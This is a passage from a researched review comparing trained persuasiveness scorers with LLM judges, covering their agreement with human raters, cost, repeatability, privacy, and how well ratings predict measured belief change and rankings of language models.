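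The comparison favored RoBERTa, which had trained on thousands of arguments rated by the same pool of people who rated the test arguments, so it could learn their particular tastes. ChatGPT had seen only three examples. The result is also dated, since Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 or anything newer.

Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence about GPT-4 in *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*. They asked nine language models to choose the better of two arguments on the same side of a topic. On pairs built from IBM's 30,497 arguments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 matched the panel's preferences less well than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, a free model. A proprietary model's general ability evidently didn't guarantee that it would agree with the panel.

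### What newer judges can do

LLM judges do better in later studies. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 of them on 631 debate speeches averaging about 600 words. Fifteen experienced raters had scored each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The researchers used a weighted kappa to measure agreement between pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches. They then replaced one member of each pair with an LLM and measured agreement again.

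Some of the LLMs agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B, an open-weight model, did slightly better. Even Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B, small enough to run on modest hardware, did better than GPT-4o by this measure. When the researchers instead compared each judge's ranking with the average of all fifteen raters, larger models generally did better, though OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still did poorly. Using a proprietary judge therefore had no clear advantage.

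The judges' absolute scores were much less reliable. Human raters and Qwen-72B both gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4. But Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human raters' average. This kind of judge would be fine for ranking speeches, but its scores would be misleading for deciding which ones are good enough to use.

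The speeches were also fairly easy to rank. They came from seven sources, ranging from expert debaters to GPT-2, so a judge could get much of the order right just by telling the sources apart. None came from a modern language model, though people now mostly want judges for text from such models. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, all five judges they used rated them above the experts' speeches, but no human raters checked whether this was right.

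A more recent check used texts that were closer in quality. Elaraby and colleagues had asked their nine models to explain why they preferred one of two arguments. Three crowd workers then compared two explanations of the same choice and said whether the first was more, less or equally persuasive. In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues used 211 of these verdicts to validate the judge for their comparison of evaluation methods. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.62 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in the original study.

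GPT-4o gave the same answer as people 77 per cent of the time. The kappa implies chance agreement of about 40 per cent, which is plausible with three possible answers. If chance agreement was similar for GPT-4 Turbo, it matched people about 67 per cent of the time. The newer model's higher agreement is good evidence of progress, but it concerns explanations of a choice between arguments, which aren't quite the same as arguments about payday loans or the death penalty.

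GPT-4, the weaker judge, was still adequate for ranking models. In the original study, it put seven models in almost the same order as the crowd workers did, misordering only two pairs of models that were close together. Many of its errors on single comparisons must have cancelled out in the averages.

Small open judges can do far worse than this while appearing dependable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, from September 2026, had LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score 300 answers to general questions three times each. LLaMA gave the same score each time for 97 per cent of answers, and Qwen for 92 per cent. But LLaMA's scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average of nine human raters, and Qwen's at only 0.34. Disagreement among the raters can't explain these low correlations, since pairs of raters correlated at 0.97 on average. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average,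 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The answers came from a very weak model and covered subjects such as mathematics and factual knowledge, so we shouldn't assume these correlations hold for persuasion. But a repeat run can't replace a comparison with people.

None of these newer studies compared the accuracy of an LLM judge and a scorer trained on human ratings. RoBERTa's large lead from 2023 may have shrunk or disappeared, and the only way to find out is to test both kinds of model on the same new raters. A trained scorer should still be better at predicting one panel's answers to one question, because it was trained on thousands of those answers. A strong LLM judge could well be better at predicting people outside that panel.

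### How narrow a trained judge can be

The best-known case against small trained judges comes from the 2024 paper *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. As *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* summarises it, fine-tuned judges can do well in particular settings but are not general substitutes for stronger judges such as GPT-4.

A persuasion scorer only has to judge how persuasive arguments are, so losing to GPT-4 at marking mathematics or checking whether a chatbot followed instructions is no objection to it. A scorer trained on people's ratings also avoids a limit of several of the best-known fine-tuned judges, which learned from GPT-4's verdicts. In Wang and colleagues' results, a small model trained on such ratings beat a much larger one at predicting one panel's ratings, even on topics the small model hadn't seen.

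But the objection applies again if scoring arguments is a broader task than it seems. The model that Gretz and colleagues trained on arguments about the death penalty did slightly worse than guessing on arguments about evolution. The two versions of IBM's scorer performed similarly on short arguments written for the purpose but differently on sentences from debate websites. A scorer trained on crowd-written sentences from 2019 may have similar trouble with a polished 600-word speech by a current language model.

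So the criticism applies mainly when people use a scorer on text unlike its training data. A small scorer usually needs new ratings for a new setting, while people can adapt an LLM judge by rewriting its prompt.

### Tuning an open judge on human ratings

A middle option is to adjust an open LLM judge using human ratings. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) did this in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* using soft prompt tuning, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

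A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers. Soft prompt tuning puts extra lists, called "virtual tokens", in front of the ordinary prompt and adjusts them until the model's scores match the human ratings as closely as possible. Virtual tokens don't have to correspond to real words. The researchers used 32 of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, each one has 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers, less than 0.002 per cent of the model's size. The same copy of the model can then serve as several judges, each with its own small file of virtual tokens.

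The texts were replies from shopping chatbots. Three people rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation (how well it suited the customer). The researchers trained on 9,615 replies, tested on another 1,941, and measured agreement with the average human rating using Krippendorff's alpha. Tuning improved all four of their open models on all three qualities. The best, Qwen 3.5 9B, agreed with the human ratings more closely on all three than two proprietary OpenAI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra.

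That result is encouraging, but the comparison favoured the tuned model because the proprietary judges received only a short scoring guide. The choice of guide made a large difference for the untuned Qwen 3.5 9B, whose alpha for toxicity was −0.40 with the short guide and 0.76 with the full guidelines that the human raters had used. The proprietary judges might also have improved with the full guidelines, though they had less room to improve if they had understood the short guide. Tuned models did beat untuned versions of the same models that were given the full guidelines, so tuning helped beyond what better instructions achieved.

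It helped in part by making the scale clear. A toxicity score of 5 meant that a reply was not toxic at all, which is easy to get backwards. Llama 3.1 8B apparently reversed the scale when given the short guide, since flipping its scores raised its alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. An untuned judge's scores may therefore contain more information about the texts than their very low agreement suggests.

The researchers also used the test results to choose between two ways of starting the training, which makes the best figures slightly too high. This probably didn't matter much for Qwen 3.5 9B, whose results barely changed across three repeated training runs.

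Tuned judges, like small scorers, lose accuracy in new settings. The researchers tested the toxicity judges on ToxiGen, a collection of single statements with no customer or conversation. Llama 3.1 8B's alpha fell from about 0.75 on the chatbot replies to 0.41 on ToxiGen, where Qwen 3.5 9B did best with 0.62. All four models still did better on ToxiGen than they had without tuning, so they had learned something about toxicity in general as well as the habits of one set of raters.

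Nobody in this study rated arguments, and persuasiveness may be harder to learn than toxicity because people disagree about it more. But IBM's public ratings would be enough to try the same method on arguments, and training would start from a judge that already encodes far more about language and the world than BERT did in 2018.

### Cost

A trained scorer costs money to build but almost nothing to run, while a proprietary judge costs almost nothing to set up but money to run. The choice depends on how many texts there are to score and whether suitable ratings already exist.

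If a proprietary judge costs a fifth of a cent per argument, collecting as many ratings as IBM did, at 6.5 cents each, would cost about $20,000, or as much as 10 million scores from the judge. Very few studies need that many. Pauli and colleagues collected a smaller set of about 8,100 judgements at roughly 14 pence each, for £1,100 in total. That would pay for about 570,000 scores at a fifth of a penny each. Training a language model with a scorer could require that many, but comparing a few hundred speeches would not.

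Zelch and colleagues avoided this cost because IBM had published its ratings. When ratings are free, a trained scorer can be cheaper than a proprietary judge from the start, provided that the raters judged the quality the scorer is meant to measure.

Using an LLM judge carefully also costs more than the price per call suggests. Wang and colleagues ran each of their LLM experiments five times because the scores varied. Elaraby and colleagues showed GPT-4 every pair of explanations twice, once in each order, and counted a tie if its answer changed. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before scoring makes each answer longer, and companies generally charge by length. With either kind of judge, researchers also need a few hundred pounds' worth of new human ratings to show that the judge works.

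### Repeatability and privacy

A trained scorer with fixed weights gives the same text the same score each time, apart from tiny differences between machines. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine evaluation methods. The method that uses Pauli and colleagues' scorer ranked models almost identically when repeated (a correlation of 0.99), while one that uses an LLM judge to compare short texts had a correlation of 0.89. The models wrote new texts for each repeat, so not all of the difference came from the judge.

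Others can reproduce a trained scorer only if its makers publish enough information about it. IBM released a detailed paper and a public dataset for its scorer, but Zelch and colleagues still had to guess three important settings to reproduce it. If IBM had published the weights, they would not have needed to reproduce it at all.

Using a proprietary judge also means sending every text to the company that owns it. Janusko and colleagues sent OpenAI a customer profile with every request about bias or personalisation. Their customers were fictitious, but a company that checked its real conversations this way would be sharing its customers' details. The same problem arises with private conversations from a persuasion experiment or a campaign's unpublished messages. An open LLM judge run on the laboratory's own machines protects privacy just as well as a small trained scorer.

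### When the model disappears

Researchers can limit unexpected changes in a proprietary model by specifying a dated version, as Dementaviciute and colleagues did. This works only as long as the company offers that version.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had to replace a proprietary model in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, a study of whether a short course about AI makes people harder to persuade. In one part, a chatbot tried to talk people into handing over money from an imaginary $100, a task taken from OpenAI's MakeMePay test. The researchers had planned to use GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already evaluated on that test, but they could no longer access it by the time of the experiment in December 2025 and used GPT-4.1 instead.

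The lost model was the persuader rather than the judge, and the study's main result still holds because everyone faced the same replacement. But the change weakened a comparison with OpenAI's test. The chatbot got money from 32 per cent of people who hadn't taken the course, while Fan and colleagues cite success rates of up to 57 per cent when the target was another AI. They suggest that tests between AIs may overestimate how easily people are persuaded. That may be true, but the two tests used different persuaders, which could explain part of the gap.

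Losing a judge can be worse, because scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. When Dementaviciute and colleagues had a Claude model redo GPT-4o's comparisons of explanations, the two judges often disagreed on single comparisons (a kappa of 0.64) but ranked the fifteen models almost identically. A study that only needs a ranking may therefore still be valid after a change of judge, but one that tracks individual scores over time probably won't be.

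A scorer trained on human ratings is still proprietary if it is trained on a company's service and the company keeps the weights. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, for example, is a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human data, and OpenAI holds the weights. OpenAI can withdraw the model. The training data also passed through OpenAI's computers, as does every text the model scores.

| Type of judge | Human ratings needed to build it | Texts leave the laboratory | Owner can withdraw it |
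|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted proprietary LLM | None, or a few examples | Yes | Yes |
| Proprietary LLM fine-tuned through its owner's service | Many | Yes | Yes |
| Prompted open LLM, run locally | None, or a few examples | No | No |
| Open LLM with a tuned soft prompt, run locally | Many | No | No |
| Small trained scorer, run locally | Many | No | No |

Local judges also go out of date eventually, and a laboratory may want to move to a better model. A soft prompt fits only the model it was trained with, and Janusko and colleagues did not test whether it could be transferred to another. Moving will usually mean training again, so the original ratings are worth keeping along with the weights. IBM's ratings remained available after its service ended, and without them Zelch and colleagues would have had only the old scorer's output to imitate.

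## Rated persuasiveness and measured belief change

A scorer could match its raters perfectly and still predict poorly which arguments change people's minds. Long before LLMs existed, researchers who design health campaigns were debating whether ratings predict persuasion.

### Ratings and effects in campaign research

Campaign designers often show draft messages to a small audience, ask how persuasive each one is, and run the one with the highest rating. In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and a measured effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The higher-rated message was also more effective in 58 per cent of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance, given a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

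Even if the true figure is 58 per cent, choosing by ratings gains little. Suppose one message moves opinion by 4 points and another by 2. Picking at random would move opinion by 3 points on average, and picking the better one 58 per cent of the time would move it by 3.16.

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) were more hopeful in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. They combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for measurement error. They concluded that ratings are valuable for choosing campaign messages.

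The two findings are compatible because the 0.41 compares people, while the 58 per cent compares messages. Imagine two anti-smoking adverts, each shown to two smokers:

| Advert | Smoker | Rating | Change in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nearly ready to quit | 9 | 5 |
| A | Not interested in quitting | 5 | 1 |
| B | Nearly ready to quit | 8 | 6 |
| B | Not interested in quitting | 4 | 2 |

Across the four people, ratings and changes correlate at 0.88, because the smokers who are nearly ready to quit give higher ratings and change more. But advert A has the higher average rating (7 against 6) and the smaller average effect (3 against 4). Anyone choosing between adverts needs the correlation between messages' average ratings and their average effects, which was about zero (−0.05) across 35 studies in O'Keefe's review.

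Real smokers differ in much the same way. Those who already plan to quit tend to rate anti-smoking adverts more highly, so their ratings could predict who quits even if the adverts had no effect. A trained scorer predicts each argument's average rating, so evidence that people who rate an argument highly also change their beliefs more doesn't show that the scorer ranks arguments correctly.

Defenders of ratings reply that ratings are cheap to collect and still help with screening. Kim and Cappella (2019), in *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages*, present them as an efficient way to select candidates from a large number of messages. Noar and colleagues (2023) found that young people rated adverts from The Real Cost, a campaign against smoking and vaping, above control videos. This result does compare messages, but telling adverts from control videos is much easier than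 choosing the best of several professional adverts. Participants who gave higher ratings also tended to have more negative attitudes to smoking and vaping and to be less susceptible to them (absolute correlations of 0.14 to 0.37), but these correlations again compare people.

Asking raters a different question might bring ratings closer to belief change. Baig and colleagues (2021) distinguish opinions of a message from opinions about its effect on oneself, such as "This ad makes me want to quit smoking." IBM's question about recommending an argument to a friend is closer to the first kind, but the second is closer to belief change. Even so, a smoker who already wanted to quit might agree with that statement after seeing any ad.

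People are also bad at predicting what will persuade others. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* reports an experiment in which 23,167 people were randomly assigned to read political messages or no message. The researchers measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict those effects. Both groups did little better than chance, although 91 per cent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. This is a problem for datasets like Toledo and colleagues', whose raters had to say which argument most people would prefer.

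### Anthropic's before-and-after study

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) measured changes in people's views directly. The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have fixed opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side. Human volunteers and five Claude models wrote arguments for these claims, each about 250 words long.

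The 3,832 participants each rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. An argument's persuasiveness was measured as the average change in support among its three readers. Newer models wrote more persuasive arguments than older ones, and those by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from those written by humans.

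The researchers also showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change, so people weren't raising their answers after reading just anything. But people can more easily give the answer the researchers seem to want on space ethics, where they are unsure, than on the temperature at which water freezes. A better control group would answer the same question twice without reading about it in between. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* by having control participants discuss an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. GPT-5 still moved opinion significantly more when the conversation was about the question itself.

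Anthropic also tried to automate its experiment by having models read the arguments and report any change in their views. The models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness". The researchers suggest that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

Noise in the human data may also explain Anthropic's poor correlations. Most readers moved by 0 or 1 point, and a later reanalysis found that one reader's change barely predicted another's, even when both had started from the same view. The reanalysis also tested how well three OpenAI models could predict a reader's second answer from the claim, the argument and the reader's first answer. After a statistical adjustment, GPT-4o was exactly right 53 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 51 per cent and GPT-4o mini 43 per cent. These figures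 are unimpressive because always predicting no change would often be right too. Still, the models predicted a reader's change almost as well as another reader's change did, so the poor correlations don't show that LLMs are worse at this than people.

Labruna and colleagues used the same data to test their system, which scores six persuasion strategies. Its typical error was 0.82 points, compared with 1.44 and 1.55 for two simple prompts. The comparison does not include a baseline that guesses the same change for every reader. If every reader had moved by 0 or 1 point, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.5. Some readers moved further, so the baseline's error would be higher, but it could still be hard to beat.

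### Predicting which reply wins a delta

Posters on Change My View award deltas to replies that change their view, and these deltas are a less artificial record of belief change. In the 2016 study *Winning Arguments*, Tan and colleagues paired successful replies with similarly worded unsuccessful replies to the same post, so that both would cover similar topics. They fitted a logistic regression to features of language and style. According to *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, the regression predicted deltas fairly well but had difficulty identifying which posters would change their minds at all.

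Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested newer methods on pairs from this collection:

| Method | Study | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | *A Hybrid Theory* (2025) | 56.5% |
| LLM chooses between the replies | *A Hybrid Theory* (2025) | 57–65% |
| LLM scores six strategies, and the higher average wins | Labruna and colleagues (2026) | 61–63% |
| LLM scores six strategies, and a small network combines them | Labruna and colleagues (2026) | 61–65% |
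| LLM rates eight features, and a random forest combines them | *A Hybrid Theory* (2025) | 73–83% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent throughout. Labruna and colleagues' best result, 64.5 per cent with OpenAI's o3, has a margin of error of about 3 points on 807 test pairs. Training a network to combine the scores clearly beat a simple average only with o3. For the other four models, the gain was too small to rule out chance.

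The result in the last row of the table would be a big advance if it held up. An LLM rated both replies from 1 to 5 on features such as how interesting, shareable and truthful they were, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, learned which ratings went with deltas. With Gemma2 as the LLM, accuracy rose from 57 per cent when the model chose a winner directly to 82 per cent when the forest used its ratings. Perceived truthfulness was consistently among the least useful features.

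There is reason to be cautious about the 2025 result, because the LLM rated both replies in a single prompt and the paper doesn't describe shuffling their order. If the winning reply usually came first and the LLM tended to rate first replies differently, its ratings could have predicted the winner regardless of what the replies said. Labruna and colleagues ruled this out by having each reply scored in its own prompt, and reached at most 64.5 per cent. Repeating the 2025 experiment with separate prompts would show whether order affected its result.

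The 2025 study also trained a simple regression on data from a separate experiment, in which ten people per message reported their belief before and after reading it. The regression predicted deltas with 54 to 64 per cent accuracy when applied to LLM ratings of the Reddit replies. It transferred only weakly to Reddit, perhaps partly because the LLM's ratings differed from the human ratings it was trained on.

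### How LLMs and people react to the same replies

LLM judges that miss the winning reply might be making random mistakes, or they might judge by different criteria from people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this on 3,016 pairs of replies. Eight LLMs saw each reply separately, played the role of the original poster and answered whether it had changed their view. Their kappa with the real posters ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had won deltas, so the LLMs agreed with the posters 54 to 59 per cent of the time.

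That agreement is low, but the study didn't test how well another person could predict the posters' reactions. Labruna and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLMs were about as good as people at recognising winning arguments. The patterns across thousands of replies are more informative than the overall agreement. Chen and colleagues estimated how nine features of a post and reply affected the odds of a delta from both the real posters and the LLMs. In this selection, a figure above 1 means the feature went with more changes of view.

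| Feature | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Original post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |

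People and LLMs both favoured longer replies with links. They differed most clearly over new material, which more often persuaded people, while LLMs preferred replies that stayed close to the post. Most of these effects are small. An odds ratio of 1.15, for example, raises a 50 per cent chance to 53.5 per cent. They are also only associations, since nobody rewrote the replies to change one feature at a time.

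The LLMs gave too little weight to emotion. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded the real poster 42 per cent of the time but the LLMs only 24 per cent. There were only about 60 such replies, so the human figure could be off by about 12 points. The evidence on credibility is firmer because it comes from about 900 replies, which combined logic, emotion and an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or expert sources. These persuaded the real poster 57 per cent of the time and the LLMs 66 per cent on average.

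Moore and colleagues found that people changed their views less when the persuader relied more on credibility, both in conversations with GPT-5 and in a larger set of 750 earlier debates. By contrast, the posters Chen and colleagues studied responded well to appeals to credibility when replies combined them with other appeals. The effect of these appeals probably depends on the setting, so an LLM judge that always rewards them will sometimes be wrong.

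The prompt also had a large effect on the LLMs' answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 per cent of replies when it played the poster, but about 20 per cent when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. Its overall error rate hardly changed, at 46 and 47 per cent. All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers, and the features that influenced their answers mostly moved closer to those that mattered to people. An observer prompt therefore seems the better choice for a judge, but the share of arguments the judge accepts cannot be used to estimate how many people they would persuade.

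### From stated views to donations

People can change what they say without changing their behaviour. The Persuasion for Good dataset contains 1,017 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained small neural networks to predict three outcomes from these conversations. The predictions accounted for 15.5 per cent of the variation in donations, 6.3 per cent in "change of mind" and 1.5 per cent in agreement to donate. The last figure was not significantly above zero.

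"Change of mind" here means agreeing to donate and then not donating, or the reverse, so it measures a mismatch between what people said and what they did rather than a change in belief. The donation result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between predicted and actual amounts, which is useful for finding broad patterns but leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

Labruna and colleagues tested their strategy scores on the same dataset. Predictions from the scores had a typical error of 4.63, compared with more than 100 for directly prompted LLMs. Participants received only $2 for taking part, so the prompted LLMs had probably misjudged the sums involved. Outperforming them is therefore weak evidence that strategy scores predict generosity.

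The gap between what people say and what they do may matter less for choosing between messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared effects across 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Even if many people agree to donate and then don't, the message that gets more people to agree can still raise more money. That makes measured attitude change a reasonable training target when behaviour is too expensive to record, and a much better-supported one than ratings.

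### Why one reader's change is a noisy label

How much a reader's view changes depends on where they started. On Anthropic's scale, someone who begins at 7 can't move up, and someone at 6 can move up by only 1. If one argument is read by people who start at 6, 7 and 7 and another by people who start at 3, 3 and 4, the second will probably produce larger changes even if it is worse. Researchers can reduce this problem by predicting each reader's second answer from their first and crediting the argument only with the difference between the actual and predicted answers.

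Another solution is to argue against whichever side each person leans towards, as Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 do, so that everyone has room to change their answer. However, first answers also contain chance errors, so someone who happened to answer unusually low will tend to answer higher the second time, whatever they read. A control group is needed to show how much of the change this explains.

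Readers also differ in how readily they change their minds. Moore and colleagues asked people for their view after each message from GPT-5, then sorted 84 of them into two groups by the pattern of their answers. The 44 people in one group barely changed their views. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted, so the measured effect also depends on when researchers ask. The sorting method always produces the number of groups researchers specify, so these may be two ends of a range rather than two types of person. Either way, a label from one reader may reflect that reader more than the argument.

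Differences between messages are usually small by comparison. Across 1,149 studies of 30 ways of varying a message, the typical effect was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The number of readers needed to detect a difference of d standard deviations between two messages is approximately

readers per message ≈ 16 / d²

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experiment needs about 400 readers per message. A difference of 0.1 needs about 1,600. The political experiment had about 390 observations for every message, including those from its control group.

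With fewer readers, even a perfect scorer would appear to do badly. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point and the arguments' true average effects have a standard deviation of 0.2. The ceiling is then the square root of the reliability, as it is for ratings:

| Readers per argument | Reliability of the average change | Highest correlation a scorer could reach |
|---|---|---|
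| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Anthropic had three readers per argument, so on these assumptions no automated method could have had a correlation above about 0.33 with its results. Noise also makes the ratings in O'Keefe's review look less accurate than they are. If 50 people see each of two messages and the better one has an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations, it will come out ahead in only 84 per cent of experiments. Perfect ratings would be right equally often, which is still far above the 58 per cent in the review. With an advantage of 0.1, they would be right only 69 per cent of the time.

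Training can use noisier labels than testing, because random errors tend to cancel out across many examples. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. When the total number of readers is fixed, it usually makes sense to train on many arguments with a few readers each.

Researchers could also test a scorer with fewer than 400 readers per argument by comparing groups of arguments. They could score a large pool, take the top and bottom quarters, and randomly assign each reader one argument from either group. If the scorer's correlation with the true effects were 0.4, the average belief change in the two groups should differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, under the same assumptions as in the table. About 400 readers per group, or 800 in total, would probably be enough to detect that. The arguments in both groups should cover the same topics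 and be similar in length, so that neither topic nor length could explain the difference.

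## Ranking language models with a trained scorer

Researchers rank language models with a trained scorer by giving every model the same writing task, scoring the results and testing whether the scores differ by more than chance. The ranking can be very stable and still be wrong, so it needs to be checked separately against human judgments.

### The 2024 benchmark

Pauli and colleagues built their persuasive-language scorer to rank language models. They had five models rewrite 200 new texts from the same kinds of sources as the training data. Each model rewrote each text three times, once to sound more persuasive, once to sound less persuasive, and once as a plain paraphrase. GPT-4, LLaMA3 and Mixtral had also written texts for the training data, but LLaMA2 and Mistral-7B had not. The researchers dropped seven texts because a model had answered in the wrong format, which left 193.

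The scorer rated each rewrite against its original. To compare two models, the researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every score from one model with every score from the other and counts how often the first is higher. With 193 texts, there are 37,249 pairings, and two equally good models should each score higher in about half. When the models were instructed to sound more persuasive, GPT-4 scored higher than Mistral-7B in 75 per cent of the pairings.

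| Instruction | Pairs of models separated, out of 10 | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|
| More persuasive | 4 | Mistral-7B was weaker than each of the others |
| Less persuasive | 8 | LLaMA3 toned texts down more than each of the others |
| Paraphrase only | 5 | LLaMA2 toned texts down more than GPT-4, Mixtral and Mistral-7B |

The benchmark could therefore pick out the weakest model at strengthening a text but couldn't order the other four. Those four may still differ, because the test could have missed small gaps. With 193 texts, a difference is significant only when one model wins about 56 per cent of the pairings. The test also ignores that all five models rewrote the same texts. A paired test, which compares the models text by text, would probably detect more differences.

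The researchers ran 30 of these tests with a 5 per cent cutoff, so one or two could come out significant by chance. Under a strict correction, which divides the cutoff by 30, 12 of the 17 significant differences remain significant. Those 12 include all four in the first row and all four of LLaMA3's in the second.

Changing the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before its task) had as large an effect as changing the model. LLaMA3's plain paraphrases scored higher when it wrote as a tabloid journalist than as a science journalist in about three quarters of the pairings, a lead similar to GPT-4's over Mistral-7B. Those it wrote as an "extreme right-wing politician" scored higher than those it wrote as a "right-wing politician" in about 60 per cent. Pauli and colleagues tried personas only on LLaMA3, but the size of the effect suggests that a different prompt could change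 how models rank.

Without a persona, all five models toned the texts down on average when they paraphrased. The researchers had picked source texts that already showed signs of persuasion, so this may not hold for plainer writing. Human raters also found a drop for LLaMA3, but theirs was 1.13 points and the scorer's was 0.77. If the scorer shrinks every model's score differences by a third, the ranking stays the same, but it could change if the scorer shrinks LLaMA3's more than GPT-4's. We can't tell which is happening from ratings of one model's paraphrases.

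### One scorer among nine methods

In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues ran the same frozen scorer alongside eight other published methods on fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For the scorer, each model rewrote 230 texts to sound more persuasive. The other methods' tasks included changing a simulated person's view of a political claim, talking a simulated person into giving away money, and writing misleading evidence for a false answer.

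The scorer's ranking of the models was the most repeatable of the nine methods, with a split-half reliability of 0.99. To measure this, the researchers split the texts into random halves, ranked the models on each half and correlated the two rankings, adjusting for the smaller number of texts in each half.

Length had little effect on the ranking. When the researchers controlled for how much longer each rewrite was than its original, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.93. This is reassuring, given how much GPT-4's scores rose in 2024 once it could write at any length. However, correcting for length doesn't always improve a ranking. In a set of machine-written summaries described in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), people gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting the judge for length lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

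Agreement with the other methods was much weaker. The scorer's ranking had a correlation of 0.54 with the average ranking from the other eight. One method, a debate task, was too unreliable to include in most of the analysis, and the remaining eight had an average correlation of only 0.25 with each other. Noise explains little of this disagreement, because correcting for each method's reliability raised the average only to 0.29.

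Most of the agreement came from weak models. Among the ten models the researchers ran on their own machines, average agreement was 0.35. Among the five newest models, which they accessed through online services, it was 0.00, although five models are too few for a precise estimate. The methods could therefore give different answers about which leading model is the most persuasive.

Refusals account for some of the disagreement. The researchers scored refusals as zero, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick someone into saying a secret word. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64 per cent of the paragraphs meant to support a false claim, it corrected the claim instead. Leaving out direct refusals and empty answers raised average agreement from 0.25 to 0.34. A model may therefore score low on such a task because it is unwilling to manipulate people,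 even if it would be good at it. Models are seldom unwilling to make an ordinary text more persuasive, so the trained scorer's ranking probably reflects ability more closely.

### Why a repeatable ranking can still be wrong

Split-half reliability shows that 230 texts are enough to average out chance differences between texts. It can't reveal a mistake that the scorer makes on every text, because the mistake appears in both halves. For example, a program that counted exclamation marks would also rank the fifteen models almost identically in both halves, provided that the models differed in how many they used.

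The 0.54 is better evidence, but general ability could produce much of it. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested the models on knowledge and reasoning and on following instructions, then combined the results into a capability score. The trained scorer's ranking correlated with capability at 0.58. The ranking from another method, in which an LLM judge compares explanations of a choice between arguments, correlated with it at 0.65. Two rankings with those correlations would correlate with each other at about 0.38 (0.58 × 0.65) even if they had nothing else in common. Better models may well be more persuasive, so a correlation with capability isn't a fault in itself, but two methods could agree only because both reward general ability.

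The study also cannot show whether the type of scorer matters. When the researchers grouped the methods by what produces the score, agreement averaged 0.14 within groups and 0.28 between groups, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study included only one trained scorer, so the within-group average came entirely from five pairs of other methods.

The tasks differed as well as the scorers, so if the trained scorer disagrees with a method that counts donated dollars, the cause could be either or both. The researchers suggest that the task matters more, but call this only indicative because none of their groupings was significant after they corrected for the number they tried. A direct test would have two trained scorers, two LLM judges and a panel of people rank the models using the same set of rewrites, so that any disagreement would have to come from the scoring.

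### When the scorer gets old

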